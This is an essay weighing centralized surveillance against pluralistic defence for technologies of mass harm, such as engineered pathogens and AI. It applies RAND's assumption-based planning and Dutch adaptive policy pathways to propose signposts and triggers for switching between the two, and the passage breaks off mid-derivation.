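# When to switch between centralized and pluralistic security: signposts and triggers

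## Two ways to organize security against mass harm

Some technologies allow a small number of people to kill a very large number. So far only states have acquired nuclear weapons, partly because treaties have held and fissile material is hard to produce. Engineered pathogens, and AI systems that help people design them, may require much less from an attacker. A civilization can guard against such technologies in two broad ways. Under *centralized security*, one authority or a tight coalition can monitor everyone else and stop dangerous activity. Under *pluralistic security*, many independent actors stay safe through their own defenses, through deterrence and mutual checks, and through their ability to recover from an attack. Which arrangement is safer depends largely on whether attack or defense ends up taking fewer resources. Nobody knows yet which will, so a society that picks one arrangement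 also needs some idea of what would justify moving toward the other.

### Two pictures, and the steps between them

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a form of central control in detail. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. When the software flags something, an officer at a monitoring station looks at the feed and can question the wearer, or send a police unit or a drone. He calculates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, which is less than 1 per cent of world GDP in total. The example shows what it might take to stop every attacker if the world turned out to need that,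 and Bostrom does not recommend building the system.

Vitalik Buterin (2025), who created the Ethereum blockchain, presents the opposite picture in *d/acc*, where he imagines a pandemic in 2042. Prediction markets give a 60 per cent chance of at least 10,000 cases. Scientists published the virus's sequence yesterday, and owners of pocket air testers can already download an update that detects it. Most people do nothing in response to this news, because filters and ventilation already clean the air they breathe indoors. About 60 per cent of people follow a simple protocol of wearing a mask when the tester beeps and staying home after a positive test, though nobody forces them to. That is enough to ensure that each case leads to fewer than one new case on average, and within two months a disease that might have been five times worse than Covid is gone. The story assumes that the filters are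 everywhere and that they work, which is the point in dispute.

Several authors have proposed measures that fall between these two approaches. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, recommends that governments reliably know where high-end AI chips are and keep them away from terrorists. Buterin himself writes that centralized control is a spectrum.

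| Step | What an authority can do | Example | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenses only | Nothing beyond ordinary law | Air filtering, open-source vaccines | Buterin |
| Liability | Make people pay for harm afterwards | Courts charge AI users, developers, or owners of poorly secured equipment that an AI hijacks | Buterin |
| Vetting in one domain | Decide who gets access | Background checks in some biology labs | Bostrom |
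| Chokepoint in one domain | Watch a key input and refuse dangerous customers | A few closely monitored firms sell DNA synthesis as a service; governments track AI chips | Bostrom; Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Off switch in one domain | Halt a whole activity | Industrial AI chips that stop without weekly signatures | Buterin |
| General surveillance on standby | Watch everyone, once someone turns it on | A monitoring system that mostly sits idle | Bostrom |
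| General surveillance in use | Watch and stop everyone | The High-tech Panopticon | Bostrom |

None of these authors ranks the measures this way, and the order is debatable. An off switch for large-scale computing is a blunter measure than restricting DNA synthesis, but it might affect fewer people's daily lives. The practical proposals cluster in the middle rows, including those from people who disagree about the extremes. Bostrom suggests starting with the domains where a catastrophic invention seems most likely. In biotechnology, for example, a society could let a small number of providers do DNA synthesis instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. Buterin, who distrusts central authority, would accept a chip that keeps running only if three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, sign every week. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available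 computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. A signature would work for all devices or for none, so the signing bodies could not quietly exempt a favored army.

"Switching" usually means moving one domain a step up or down this scale, while others such as encryption stay where they are, rather than replacing the whole order. A control's geographic reach also matters. Bostrom points out that without global coordination, bad actors can go to the country with the laxest rules for dangerous pathogens. A strict chokepoint in one country may therefore give less protection than a looser one that covers every country.

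### The balance today and the mature balance

The *offense-defense balance* is how hard it is to carry out an attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent it. It is well defined only for a given attacker, target and aim. For example, encryption favors a defender who wants to keep a message secret, while a new airborne virus favors an attacker who wants many people to fall ill.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the balance between offense and defense to decide how to treat each technology. They would let a technology spread if defense dominates, and restrict it if offense dominates and the harm can become catastrophic. If offense dominates but the harm stays local, they call the answer debatable. They put AI-assisted attacks with pathogens and on critical infrastructure in the restricted class. Cures take longer to develop than new pathogens, and the operators of power grids and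 water systems may leave known software flaws unpatched for years because the systems cannot stop running or the vendor has gone out of business. A web browser that updates itself often is much easier to defend. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, the forum analysts otto.barten and Martin (2025) also find that the balance differs by domain, and they do not reach an overall verdict.

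All this concerns the balance *today*. The *mature balance*, which will hold once the relevant technologies have stopped changing much, may favor the other side. In Bostrom's terms, a vulnerability opens when somebody discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction and closes when protection becomes reasonably affordable. Some may never close, because destruction keeps the advantage even when technology is about as advanced as it can get.

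The purpose of central control depends on whether attack or defense is ahead now and which will win in the end. If attack is ahead now but defense wins in the end, central control is needed only until defense catches up. Buterin calls his off switch a temporary stopgap because, in about five years, a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today. The pause is worth having only if defenders use the time. If attack wins in the end, temporary control only postpones the problem. If defense is ahead now but will lose later, the current calm is misleading, and people will see little reason to prepare.

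### The case for centralizing

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, the world will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. The condition has three features. First, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups before they act. Second, no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

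Bostrom illustrates how these combine by changing the history of the atomic bomb. In his version, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Szilard could not keep the secret for long, because others would discover it too. Governments could close physics departments, but the knowledge would still spread through leaks and foreign discoveries. They could confiscate glass and batteries after the first cities burned, but plenty would remain hidden. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. That would be over 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion, and a few hundred of them acting separately, each destroying one city, would be enough.

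Bostrom's case for surveillance rests on ruling out other remedies. Restricting materials fails when the materials are everywhere. Threats of punishment do not deter people who accept being punished. Even halving the number of people willing to attack would reduce the danger by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, since nobody knows, within several orders of magnitude, how many attackers a catastrophe would require. The two general remedies left are policing that stops attackers before they act and global governance strong enough to bind states. The strength of this argument depends on whether such a technology can be discovered. Bostrom calls that an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it can't. He also sets aside nearly all the drawbacks of the remedies.

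The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* goes further and treats the monopoly as close to unavoidable. Its writer argues that advanced AI systems could make cheap and extremely destructive weapons possible, and that the cost of training such systems keeps falling. Mutual deterrence works between two powers but breaks down as the number of powers grows. Some weapons will be easy to defend against, but a plan that relies on defense fails if even one is not. The writer suggests candidates, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which existing immune defenses might not recognize), and concludes that a central authority, probably the United States and China together, has to control the technology before it spreads. otto.barten and Martin reach a similar point from the defender's side. They argue that layers of imperfect protection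 can add up to good protection, unless victory in a single domain is enough for a takeover.

The logic holds up well. If a weapon is cheap, catastrophic and impossible to defend against, and someone is willing to use it, spreading it widely is fatal. The argument is weaker where it assumes that a monopoly could do better. A weapon cheap enough to overwhelm defenders is also too cheap for inspectors to control, as the confiscated glass in the Szilard story shows. The forum writer proposes acting before the capability gets cheap, which makes the whole argument depend on timing.

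### The case for pluralism

The abbreviation d/acc stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means building technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and choosing those that do not give more power to a central authority. Buterin accepts that free and decentralized societies do badly where defense is hard, and that the likely result is a war of all against all, followed by rule of the strongest. But he disputes that the balance between attack and defense is fixed, since air filters, secure software and fast open vaccines all shift it toward defense.

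He also thinks the risk often comes from the central authority itself. In a 2024 interview with the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at 8 or 9 per cent, and said he also takes seriously the fear of an AI-backed world government, "the most powerful Big Brother from which there is no escape".

A second argument for pluralism is that attackers can be deterred even without better shields. An attacker who hopes to stay hidden faces an *attacker's dilemma*, because he has to get every stage of an operation right and a defender needs to notice only one. This reverses the defender's dilemma that security people often describe, in which the defender must hold every point and the attacker needs only one gap. After the IRA bombed Margaret Thatcher's hotel in Brighton in 1984, it said that it had to be lucky only once. A calculating attacker holds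 back whenever *q* × *L* is larger than *G*, where *q* is the chance that somebody identifies him, *L* is what he then loses, and *G* is his gain from the attack. Police and courts keep both *q* and *L* high inside a country. States can do something similar to each other through inspections, sanctions and retaliation, with no ruler above them.

Big plots are also hard to hide. Suppose, for illustration, that each participant has an independent 2 per cent chance of giving the plot away. The chance that at least one does is about 64 per cent with fifty participants and about 10 per cent with five. A technology that lets five people do the work of fifty therefore removes most of this protection, even if the attackers are just as rational. The inequality also does not apply to the apocalyptic residual, or to an attacker strong enough to wipe out everyone who might punish him.

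Deterrence looks much more effective among states than against small groups, and the strategy proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues treats the two differently. States would deter one another from a grab for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project, and would also restrict what terrorists can get. They reject a single national project that aims at a monopoly, because rivals probably wouldn't wait for it to succeed. The strategy combines pluralism among the great powers with central control over nearly everyone else, so it doesn't fit neatly into either the centralized or the pluralistic model.

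A commenter under *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* defends spread-out power on different grounds. The post argues that if a few people held all the power, even a small altruistic urge among them would keep everyone else comfortable. The commenter replies that people also have an urge to dominate, and that the masses gained political weight only when firearms let a peasant kill a knight. In North Korea, for example, nuclear weapons protect the regime from foreign powers, but citizens have nothing comparable to use against the regime. On this view, cheap offensive weapons are desirable because they protect the weak from the strong. The history is simplified, and the argument works only for weapons whose damage is limited and can be aimed. The commenter does assume limited damage, with a handful of people able to hurt a great power but not defeat it. Rifles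 meet both conditions, but contagious pathogens don't, because they would also kill the people they were meant to protect.

### What would change each side's mind

If the centralizers are wrong, we should see dangerous capabilities spread while the damage stays bounded. People would attempt attacks, and defenders would catch or absorb them at falling cost. Affordable defenses would appear even against hard cases such as mirror life. It would also count against central control if the authorities caused more harm than the scattered attackers they were meant to stop.

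The pluralists would be wrong if years of serious investment produced no affordable defense against even one cheap, catastrophic weapon. Short of that, they should worry if attackers regularly escaped identification, or if many people whom punishment does not deter gained the means of mass killing. Buterin's version could also fail if the filters and testers worked but stayed in warehouses.

Some of these observations are harder to make than others. Bostrom's hypothesis concerns what happens "at some point", so no number of years without a catastrophe can refute it. The clearest evidence against pluralism is a catastrophe, which comes too late to be useful. Under a monopoly, nobody outside the center may handle the technology, so nobody learns whether open defenses would have worked.

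Waiting until the danger is obvious is therefore a poor plan. Bostrom expects a full surveillance system to take many years to build, while the warning might come only hours or days ahead. Building one now, based on a hypothesis he leaves open, means accepting what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". Buterin's chip is meant as a middle option. The switch is built in advance, and its keyholders use it if warning signs appear that near-superintelligent AI is starting to risk catastrophic damage. But Buterin does not say which signs would count or how strong they would have to be.

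Signposts and triggers can fill in that blank. A *signpost* is something observable that people track to test an assumption behind the current arrangement, and a *trigger* is the value at which they should take an action they have already prepared. For DNA synthesis, the signpost might be a small team's cost of assembling a dangerous virus from mail-order fragments, and the prepared action might be a move from vetting customers to licensing a handful of providers. Before anyone can set a trigger, they have to know which assumptions must hold for the current arrangement to work.

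## Which assumptions each arrangement depends on

The US Army faced a similar planning problem when the Cold War ended. Its planners had been extrapolating trends to find the most likely future, then planning for it. This works reasonably well when that future has at least an even chance of arriving, but after the Soviet Union collapsed, no single future was that likely. RAND, a nonprofit research institute, had been developing an alternative for an Army exercise that looked up to 30 years ahead. In the method described in *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), planners start from their existing plan, work out which assumptions must hold for it to succeed, and then watch whether those assumptions continue to hold.

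### The five steps

In assumption-based planning, an assumption is any claim about the future that a plan depends on, whether or not anybody wrote it down and however sure people are of it. Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* illustrates the method's steps with a plan for dinner for two on a restaurant patio.

1. List the assumptions. Both people are free on Friday, the patio has a table, the evening stays dry and the car works.
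2. Pick out the assumptions that are both *load-bearing* and *vulnerable*. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change of plan. It is vulnerable if some plausible event could overturn it within the planning period. The dinner always depends on the guest being free, but that is much less certain on a first date than on a spouse's birthday.
3. Find signposts. If Friday morning's forecast is for rain, it may be time to move the dinner indoors.
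4. Choose *shaping actions*, which make an assumption more likely to hold. Reserving the table is one, and so is taking an unreliable car to the repair shop.
5. Choose *hedging actions*, which prepare for the assumption failing anyway. One is to ask a neighbor in advance whether you could borrow their car.

Hedging takes the most work, because planners have to think through a situation they hope to avoid. Dewar and his coauthors recommend inventing a world in which the assumption has already failed and planning for that world. In their example, the oil company Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform, and its planners imagined the Soviet Union opening up and selling cheap gas to Europe. Shell worked to cut the platform's cost and avoided buying oil fields and other companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months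 earlier. RAND now runs similar exercises about artificial general intelligence. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants respond to an imagined national crisis that is also a step toward a world transformed by AI.

In Dewar's own military case, his team found that a proposed Army doctrine rested on an unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. He dates this work to 1987, though the 1993 report that seems to describe it uses a draft from September 1990. The report lists 23 assumptions behind the draft, eight of them unstated. Many turned out not to matter much. For example, the Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces, but the doctrine would hardly change if the Army had to fight alone. The doctrine would be in serious trouble, however, if the long-range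 weapons stopped working.

For that assumption, the signposts were public demonstrations of technology that defeats stealth or precision guidance, followed by armies fielding it. The main shaping action was research to keep the weapons effective. The team also wanted some hedging straight away because warning might not come, just as anti-tank weapons had come as a surprise in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. According to Dewar, the Army changed the doctrine to say explicitly that the United States had to maintain its lead.

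### What pluralistic security depends on

Nobody seems to have published an application of these steps to the choice between centralized and pluralistic security. The lists of assumptions below, and the actions attached to them, are therefore new, and no planner has tested them. They draw on the arguments of Bostrom, Buterin and the others, who mostly leave their assumptions unstated.

Pluralistic security depends on defense staying affordable. The air filters in Buterin's pandemic story, for example, have to be cheap enough for landlords and schools to install without being ordered to. Defense can cost more than attack as long as the total stays within what governments and households will pay, because defenders usually have far more money than attackers.

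It also requires that capable actors, meaning those who could cause mass casualties if they chose to, be either few or deterrable. Suppose that Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, the share of people who would attack despite the threat of punishment, is one in a million, and that the share is the same among capable people. The expected number of willing attackers is then 0.01 among 10,000 capable people and 10 among 10 million. A tool that makes the attack easier can therefore break this assumption by making more people capable, even if nobody's motives change.

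Some attacks will succeed, so enough people and institutions must survive them to recover and to fix whatever let the attacks through. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies a related idea to states racing toward artificial general intelligence. Inspired by developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, it proposes to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. A state gains less from attacking something that will soon be running again. Resilience could therefore be both a shaping action and a hedging action.

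The remaining assumption is that defenses will spread before the means of attack do. This can fail even if defense eventually has the advantage. For example, if instructions for making an engineered virus leak two years before factories can produce cheap vaccines that would stop any such virus, millions of people could die in the meantime.

### What centralized security depends on

Centralized security assumes that the authority can see enough to enforce its controls. How much it must see depends on the kind of control. To run a chokepoint in DNA synthesis, inspectors have to know where the synthesis machines are. In Bostrom's Panopticon, they have to know what everyone is doing with their hands. In either case, the assumption would fail if equipment were small and cheap enough to hide, or if inspectors took bribes.

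The authority must also use its powers only to prevent mass harm. A government that can find hidden pathogen laboratories can probably use the same powers to find dissidents' printing presses. The all-or-nothing signatures in Buterin's off switch are a shaping action against such abuse.

A central authority also risks failing everywhere at once. If a hundred countries screen DNA orders in different ways, an error in one country's software usually affects only that country, but if they all use the same list of dangerous sequences, an attacker who finds a gap in it can exploit that gap in every country. A coup at the center could also affect all of them.

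Finally, people must be able to loosen the control later. This assumption matters only if defense eventually overtakes attack, because otherwise loosening the control would be a mistake. Since nobody knows whether defense will overtake attack, planners have to treat the assumption as essential. Bostrom's cost estimate for the Panopticon matters less, because the argument for the system would hardly change if the real cost were twice as high.

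Unlike RAND's use of the method, these lists give full weight to assumptions about the authority's own conduct, which make up most of the assumptions behind centralized security. Dewar and his coauthors were mainly interested in assumptions about things the Army had little or no control over, and much less in how the Army itself would behave. An authority that applied the method to itself could easily leave out assumptions about its own conduct. These lists include them because most of the people who have to choose an arrangement will not run the authority, and may have little control over it once it has its powers.

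### From assumptions to actions

| Assumption | What would break it | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pluralistic:* defense stays affordable | A weapon that costs little to make and a fortune to stop | Attack-to-defense cost ratio for the worst attacks | Pay for research on cheaper filters, tests and secure software | Draft licensing rules for a chokepoint and leave them unused |
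| *Pluralistic:* capable actors are few or deterrable | Tools that let a handful of people do the work of a large team | Estimated number of capable actors; share of attackers whom police identify | Vet buyers of the most dangerous tools; improve forensics | Keep records that would let officials trace key equipment in an emergency |
| *Pluralistic:* successful attacks stay survivable | A pathogen that spreads faster than people can respond; a long blackout across a continent | Losses and recovery times in real attacks and in drills | Separate power grids and networks so that failures stay local | Store food, protective masks and spare grid parts |
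| *Pluralistic:* defenses spread before the means of attack | A dangerous capability becomes public while the defense is still in trials | Time until attackers get a capability, compared with time until most people have the defense | Give defenders early access | Agree in advance who may delay a release, and for how long |
| *Centralized:* the authority sees what it must | Equipment that is easy to hide; corrupt inspectors | Share of planted test violations that inspectors catch | Monitor inputs that are hard to hide or replace | Keep ordinary defenses working for the attack that inspectors miss |
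| *Centralized:* it uses its powers only for that purpose | Officials search the data for political opponents | Uses outside the mandate that independent auditors find; audits that officials refuse | Divide the keys among bodies that distrust each other | Keep courts, police and press outside the authority's command |
| *Centralized:* it does not fail everywhere at once | A coup; a flaw in software that every office uses | Results of drills in which the center goes offline | Use different systems in different regions | Train regional offices to work alone |
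| *Centralized:* people can loosen it later | Officials who benefit from permanence; no skilled defenders left outside | Share of temporary powers that actually lapse on time | Make every power expire unless a legislature renews it | Keep independent laboratories and defense firms in business |

Dewar and his coauthors want a signpost to be unambiguous and genuine, meaning not faked. They found that technological signposts usually came closest, because an army has to demonstrate and field a new weapon before fighting with it, and other countries can often see both steps. Political change was much harder to read. In one future the team imagined, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. They concluded that even UN intervention in three of the next four conflicts would not prove that this was happening.

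The cost of an attack resembles the technological signposts, although attackers may hide what they can do. Misuse of power by a central authority is more like the political signposts, but it is harder to track because the authority holds most of the records. Clean figures from the authority's own auditors would be weak evidence that it is not misusing power, so outsiders need to collect the data. They have to secure access to the records before they give the authority its powers.

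The table also treats each assumption as if it could fail alone, a simplification Dewar and his coauthors chose deliberately. With *M* vulnerable assumptions there are 2^*M* − 1 possible combinations of failures, so the eight assumptions here would mean planning for 255 cases instead of eight. They allow exceptions when a combination clearly needs special attention, and at least one does here. If a technology makes mass killing much cheaper, it can raise the cost of defense, increase the number of capable actors and leave less time to spread protection. Three of the pluralistic assumptions would then weaken together for the same reason, and anyone who counted them as three independent warnings would be too confident.

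The same technology could also break an assumption behind centralized security, because a central authority may not be able to see an attack coming if it needs only common equipment. The failure of one arrangement therefore does not by itself justify switching to the other. People should check that the authority could actually see the activity it is supposed to stop before they centralize, and that affordable defenses exist and people have them before they loosen control. If neither set of assumptions holds, it is probably best to work on whichever broken assumption is easiest to repair.

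Planners cannot take every action in the table at once, so Dewar and his coauthors offer a test. An action can wait if planners expect a warning early enough to act before the assumption fails, or if no warning is likely but people could carry out the action quickly after the failure. Planners should consider taking all other actions now. By this test, the licensing rules could stay in draft if officials could impose them within weeks of a warning. Regional offices that cannot yet work alone should start training now, because a coup may come without warning and training takes time. The answers depend on lead time, which is how long an arrangement takes to start working after planners decide on it. The review *Adapt or Perish* covers assumption-based planning and several other approaches, including dynamic adaptive policy pathways, which also maps the order in which people might move from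 one plan to another.

Hedging can backfire as well. Dewar and his coauthors give the example of meeting a wild animal. The right shaping action is to stand your ground and look fierce. Backing away, the hedge, would give you a head start if the animal attacked, but it may provoke the attack. Similarly, a pluralistic society that builds a surveillance system just in case has created what it wants to avoid, and some people will want to use it. A central authority that lets independent laboratories keep working on defenses, so that it can loosen control later, gives more people access to dangerous technology. Their 1993 report suggests developing such hedges in secret or waiting until the shaping actions are clearly failing. Secrecy is a bad choice for surveillance powers because the public could not check them, and waiting works only if the signposts give enough notice.

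### How far to trust the method

Assumption-based planning starts with a written plan, and Dewar (2002), in the chapter *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool*, says that it is not useful for planning from scratch. The plan should also be close to something people could carry out. RAND once tried the method on an Army list of every modernization project worth having, with no limit on cost. The list covered almost anything that might happen, so its assumptions were too general to be useful. The method suited the plan only after the Army had applied a budget and made choices.

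Bostrom's Panopticon and Buterin's pandemic story describe what each arrangement could look like, but include little about what a government would give up to pay for it. This is why the table gives no figure for "affordable." The method would probably work better on a narrower plan with a budget and a named agency, such as one country's rules for DNA synthesis over ten years.

An assumption that nobody thinks of is a bigger worry. For their Army work, Dewar and his coauthors asked a group of experts to imagine waking after 30 years of sleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army's job would be. The questions showed which changes the experts considered plausible. Sixteen people started the exercise and 14 finished. All worked at RAND, though almost half were Army officers on assignment there. The exercise widens people's thinking, but it can't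 produce a possibility that none of them has in mind.

The eight assumptions above have at least one gap of this kind, because they all treat people as the ones in control. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that humanity needs two things before it can realize the benefits of AI: enough stability among competing actors, and a form of coexistence with AI in which humans keep meaningful agency. The first resembles the concerns in the table, but the second is missing. Both pluralistic defenses and central surveillance might rely heavily on AI systems, and neither would work as intended if people lost control of those systems. A fuller list would include, for both arrangements, the assumption that people keep that control. To find such gaps, Dewar suggests showing the list to newcomers and telling them that these are all the assumptions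 the planners could think of, which invites them to add one. Supporters of each arrangement would be good reviewers of the other's list.

Iley and Bil, in *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions during the In-Service Phase*, compared the method with engineers' risk management procedures. They found no explicit step for identifying why an assumption might fail, and no regular review once planning is over. The first criticism seems too harsh, since the 1993 report has planners record the different ways each assumption could fail. The second matters more for a choice that may stay open for decades. Dewar does recommend revisiting old assumptions, but somebody has to be responsible for doing it, or the list will go out of date while people continue to watch its signposts.

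There is little evidence that the method prevents surprises. Dewar says this is difficult to measure directly, and his examples show why. The United States kept its lead in long-range weapons, so the failure that the changed doctrine was meant to address never happened. In late 2000, his team told a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume continued economic growth. The market fell before the company had fully considered a downturn. Dewar describes the company as neither entirely prepared nor entirely surprised.

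Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, examined step-by-step methods that intelligence analysts use to challenge their own thinking. One of these, the key assumptions check, closely resembles the first steps of Dewar's method. They found little or no evidence on whether particular techniques correct the errors they are designed to correct. In a small sample of intelligence publications, those that used the techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes, but the sample cannot show that the techniques were the reason. They also cite studies in which appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in the view they already preferred. Similarly, a group that already favors one arrangement could complete all five steps of Dewar's method and become more confident in its preference.

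The 1993 report says that following a single plan over time cannot prove the method's value unless a competing plan runs alongside it. Countries could provide that comparison for local controls, for example by adopting different rules for DNA synthesis. An arrangement that covers the whole world leaves no competing arrangement to compare it with.

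## How early a trigger must fire

Assumption-based planning lets planners delay an action if they can expect a warning in time. Some flood defenses take 20 to 30 years to put in place, so Dutch water planners work out how early the warning must come by counting back from the point when current measures will stop working.

### Routes instead of a single plan

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) assumes that every policy will eventually stop meeting its objective. The condition under which this happens is the policy's *tipping point*, and the date when it happens, the policy's "sell-by date", depends on how the future turns out. For example, a set of pumps might cope with half a meter of sea-level rise, which could arrive in 2070 or in 2130. Planners need only a rough date, such as 50 years from now on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

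They then draw their options like a metro map. Each policy is a line, its tipping point is a terminal, and transfer stations mark where planners can switch to another policy. In one simple example, the current policy starts missing its targets after four years, and four others could replace it. Two of them would work for the rest of the century. Another would fail within about five years, so planners would soon have to switch again. The last would work in every scenario except one.

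A route is a dead end if its line stops and no transfer is left, and an earlier choice can cause this. Haasnoot and colleagues apply the method to the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies large parts of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. If the government protected the surrounding land with huge pumps and kept the lake at its present level, it could no longer raise the lake to store more water.

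The existing policy for the lake looked adequate for about 30 years, and small improvements would add roughly ten. Raising the lake by 1.1 meters would be adequate beyond 2100, but it is expensive and may never be necessary. The suggested plan therefore starts with more efficient water use and restricts building outside the dikes so that a later government can still raise the lake. In newer model runs, the existing policy stays adequate for about 50 years instead of 30, so these dates are rough.

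Assumption-based planning protects one plan from failing, while planners who use pathways planning expect to replace the plan at some point and focus mainly on which replacements will still be available by then. Pathways planning suits the choice between centralized and pluralistic security, since neither arrangement has to be permanent. It also demands more of planners, who need a clear objective before they can say when a policy has failed. Haasnoot and her coauthors found that policymakers sometimes prefer to keep their targets vague. A government that wants only "safety from engineered pathogens" cannot identify its tipping point, where the current policy stops meeting the objective.

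By the time a policy reaches its tipping point, it is too late to start building its replacement. The *decision point* is the last moment when people can choose a replacement and still have it working before the old policy fails. It precedes the tipping point by the replacement's lead time. Suppose that vetting the customers of DNA synthesis companies will stop being adequate in 2040. If licensing a few providers takes two years and a worldwide inspectorate takes eight, the decision point is 2038 for licensing and 2032 for the inspectorate, so waiting rules out the slowest options first.

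### What the Dutch planners decided to watch

The Delta Programme, the Dutch national program for flood protection and fresh water, set up a Signal Group of ten experts to say when the plan needs to change. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes five criteria for choosing signposts. A signpost has to be measurable. It has to be timely, changing noticeably while people can still prepare and carry out the next step. It has to be reliable, with few false or missed alarms. It has to convince the people who must act, which is more likely if it fits what they already see and they trust its source. Finally, it has to be tied to an institution that can act on it.

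A signpost can meet some of these criteria and fail others. The cost of assembling a dangerous virus might give early notice, but it is hard to measure, and a health ministry with no authority over synthesis companies could do little about it. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (2019) proposes a different list: relevance, observability, completeness and parsimony. Completeness and parsimony are useful additions because they apply to the whole set of signposts, which could all miss the same danger even if each one is good.

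The Dutch planners also distinguish signposts that track causes from those that track performance. Sea level is a cause of flooding, while flood damage shows how well the defenses perform. Causes usually give an earlier and clearer signal because fewer other things affect them, whereas damage also depends, for example, on how many houses people build near the river. But officials often find damage more convincing, since preventing it is their job. The same trade-off applies to security, where a falling cost of attack might give years of notice but persuade few people. A successful attack would persuade almost everyone, but it would come too late.

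To estimate when signals would appear, the planners generated many artificial records of the weather and rivers, some assuming the current climate and others assuming 4°C of warming by 2100. They then tested, year by year, when the warming became detectable at the 5 per cent significance level. In half of the warming records, a trend in the precipitation deficit (how far rainfall falls short of evaporation) appeared between about 2025 and 2035. A trend in average summer river flow appeared only around 2035 to 2045. A country that needed new water storage by 2050, and took 20 years to build it, could use the first signal but not the second. These dates depend on a steep warming scenario, and slower warming would probably take longer to detect.

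Even after this work, the programme set no numerical trigger values. The signal could be a detectable trend or a change in how often something happened.

### What has happened since

Sea level rise on the Dutch coast shows how long it can take to detect a change. The sea rose by 1.8 millimeters a year until about thirty years ago and by 2.9 millimeters a year after that, according to PreventionWeb's *Sea level on Dutch coast rose further in 2022*. The same article says that Deltares, the research institute that monitors the sea level, had described the rise as constant in two earlier reports. Riccardo Riva and colleagues at TU Delft found that they could identify such an acceleration in a record of at least 40 years if about 20 of those years came after it began. The delay was therefore two or three decades, even though people had measured the sea level since 1890. The delay did little harm,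 because over thirty years the faster rate raised the sea only about three centimeters more than the old rate would have.

The response to a warning about Antarctica was slow for a different reason. In March 2016, *Nature* published a study suggesting that the ice there could break up faster than expected. The government started a research program in 2019, according to Delta Programme's *What’s happening with sea level rise?* An interim report followed in 2023, and Delta Programme's *Sea Level Rise Knowledge Programme* says the full overview is due in September 2026. Research is a sensible first response to an uncertain signal, but taking ten years over it would be disastrous if the danger doubled every ten months.

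Rivers have given a stronger signal. Petersen, van ’t Klooster and Schasfoort (2024), in *Advies Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma 2024*, report that low river flows are falling in northwestern Europe, mainly since the mid-1990s. The Rhine's average summer flow already seems to be below the likely range for 2050 in a fairly dry scenario. This looks earlier than the simulated date of 2035 to 2045, but the two are not directly comparable. The strong signal comes from combining data from ten rivers and several measures of low flow, while the trend in the Rhine's summer average is only "possible". People taking more water from the rivers may also explain part of the decline. The group advised the programme to study whether to bring some measures forward.

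The tie to an institution that can act has been weaker. In 2018 the programme named eight indicators, but the Signal Group did not monitor them systematically, according to *Resultaten externe evaluatie Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma en aanbevelingen voor vervolg* (Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk, 2022). The group also had no direct link to the review in which the programme revises its strategy every six years. Six of the 15 people interviewed for the evaluation seriously doubted that the group added much, although everyone agreed that somebody should look for signals. Petersen later became the group's chair. The Delta Commissioner, who leads the programme, chose to keep the group as a light advisory body with its original task, according to Deltaprogramma (2024).

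Money is another obstacle. The programme is revising its main decisions of 2014, and a member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, complained in 2026 that the programme's fund was already too small. The Dutch experience suggests that a trigger should allow time for people to notice a change, accept that it is real and pay for a response.

### When the danger keeps doubling

These delays are manageable when a quantity grows by a fairly constant amount each year. At 2.9 millimeters a year, the sea rises about 15 centimeters in half a century, so planners could set the trigger 15 centimeters below the critical level and have 50 years to respond. Some quantities that matter for security may instead double at regular intervals. For example, the number of capable actors could grow this way if the tools keep getting cheaper and easier to use.

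Suppose that the number doubles every *d* months. After it passes the trigger, officials need some time to find out and decide to act, which is the *detection delay*. The new arrangement then takes its lead time to start working. Over both periods together, the number doubles (lead time + detection delay)/*d* times. If it is to reach the critical value no earlier than the new arrangement starts working, the trigger has to be that many halvings below the critical value:

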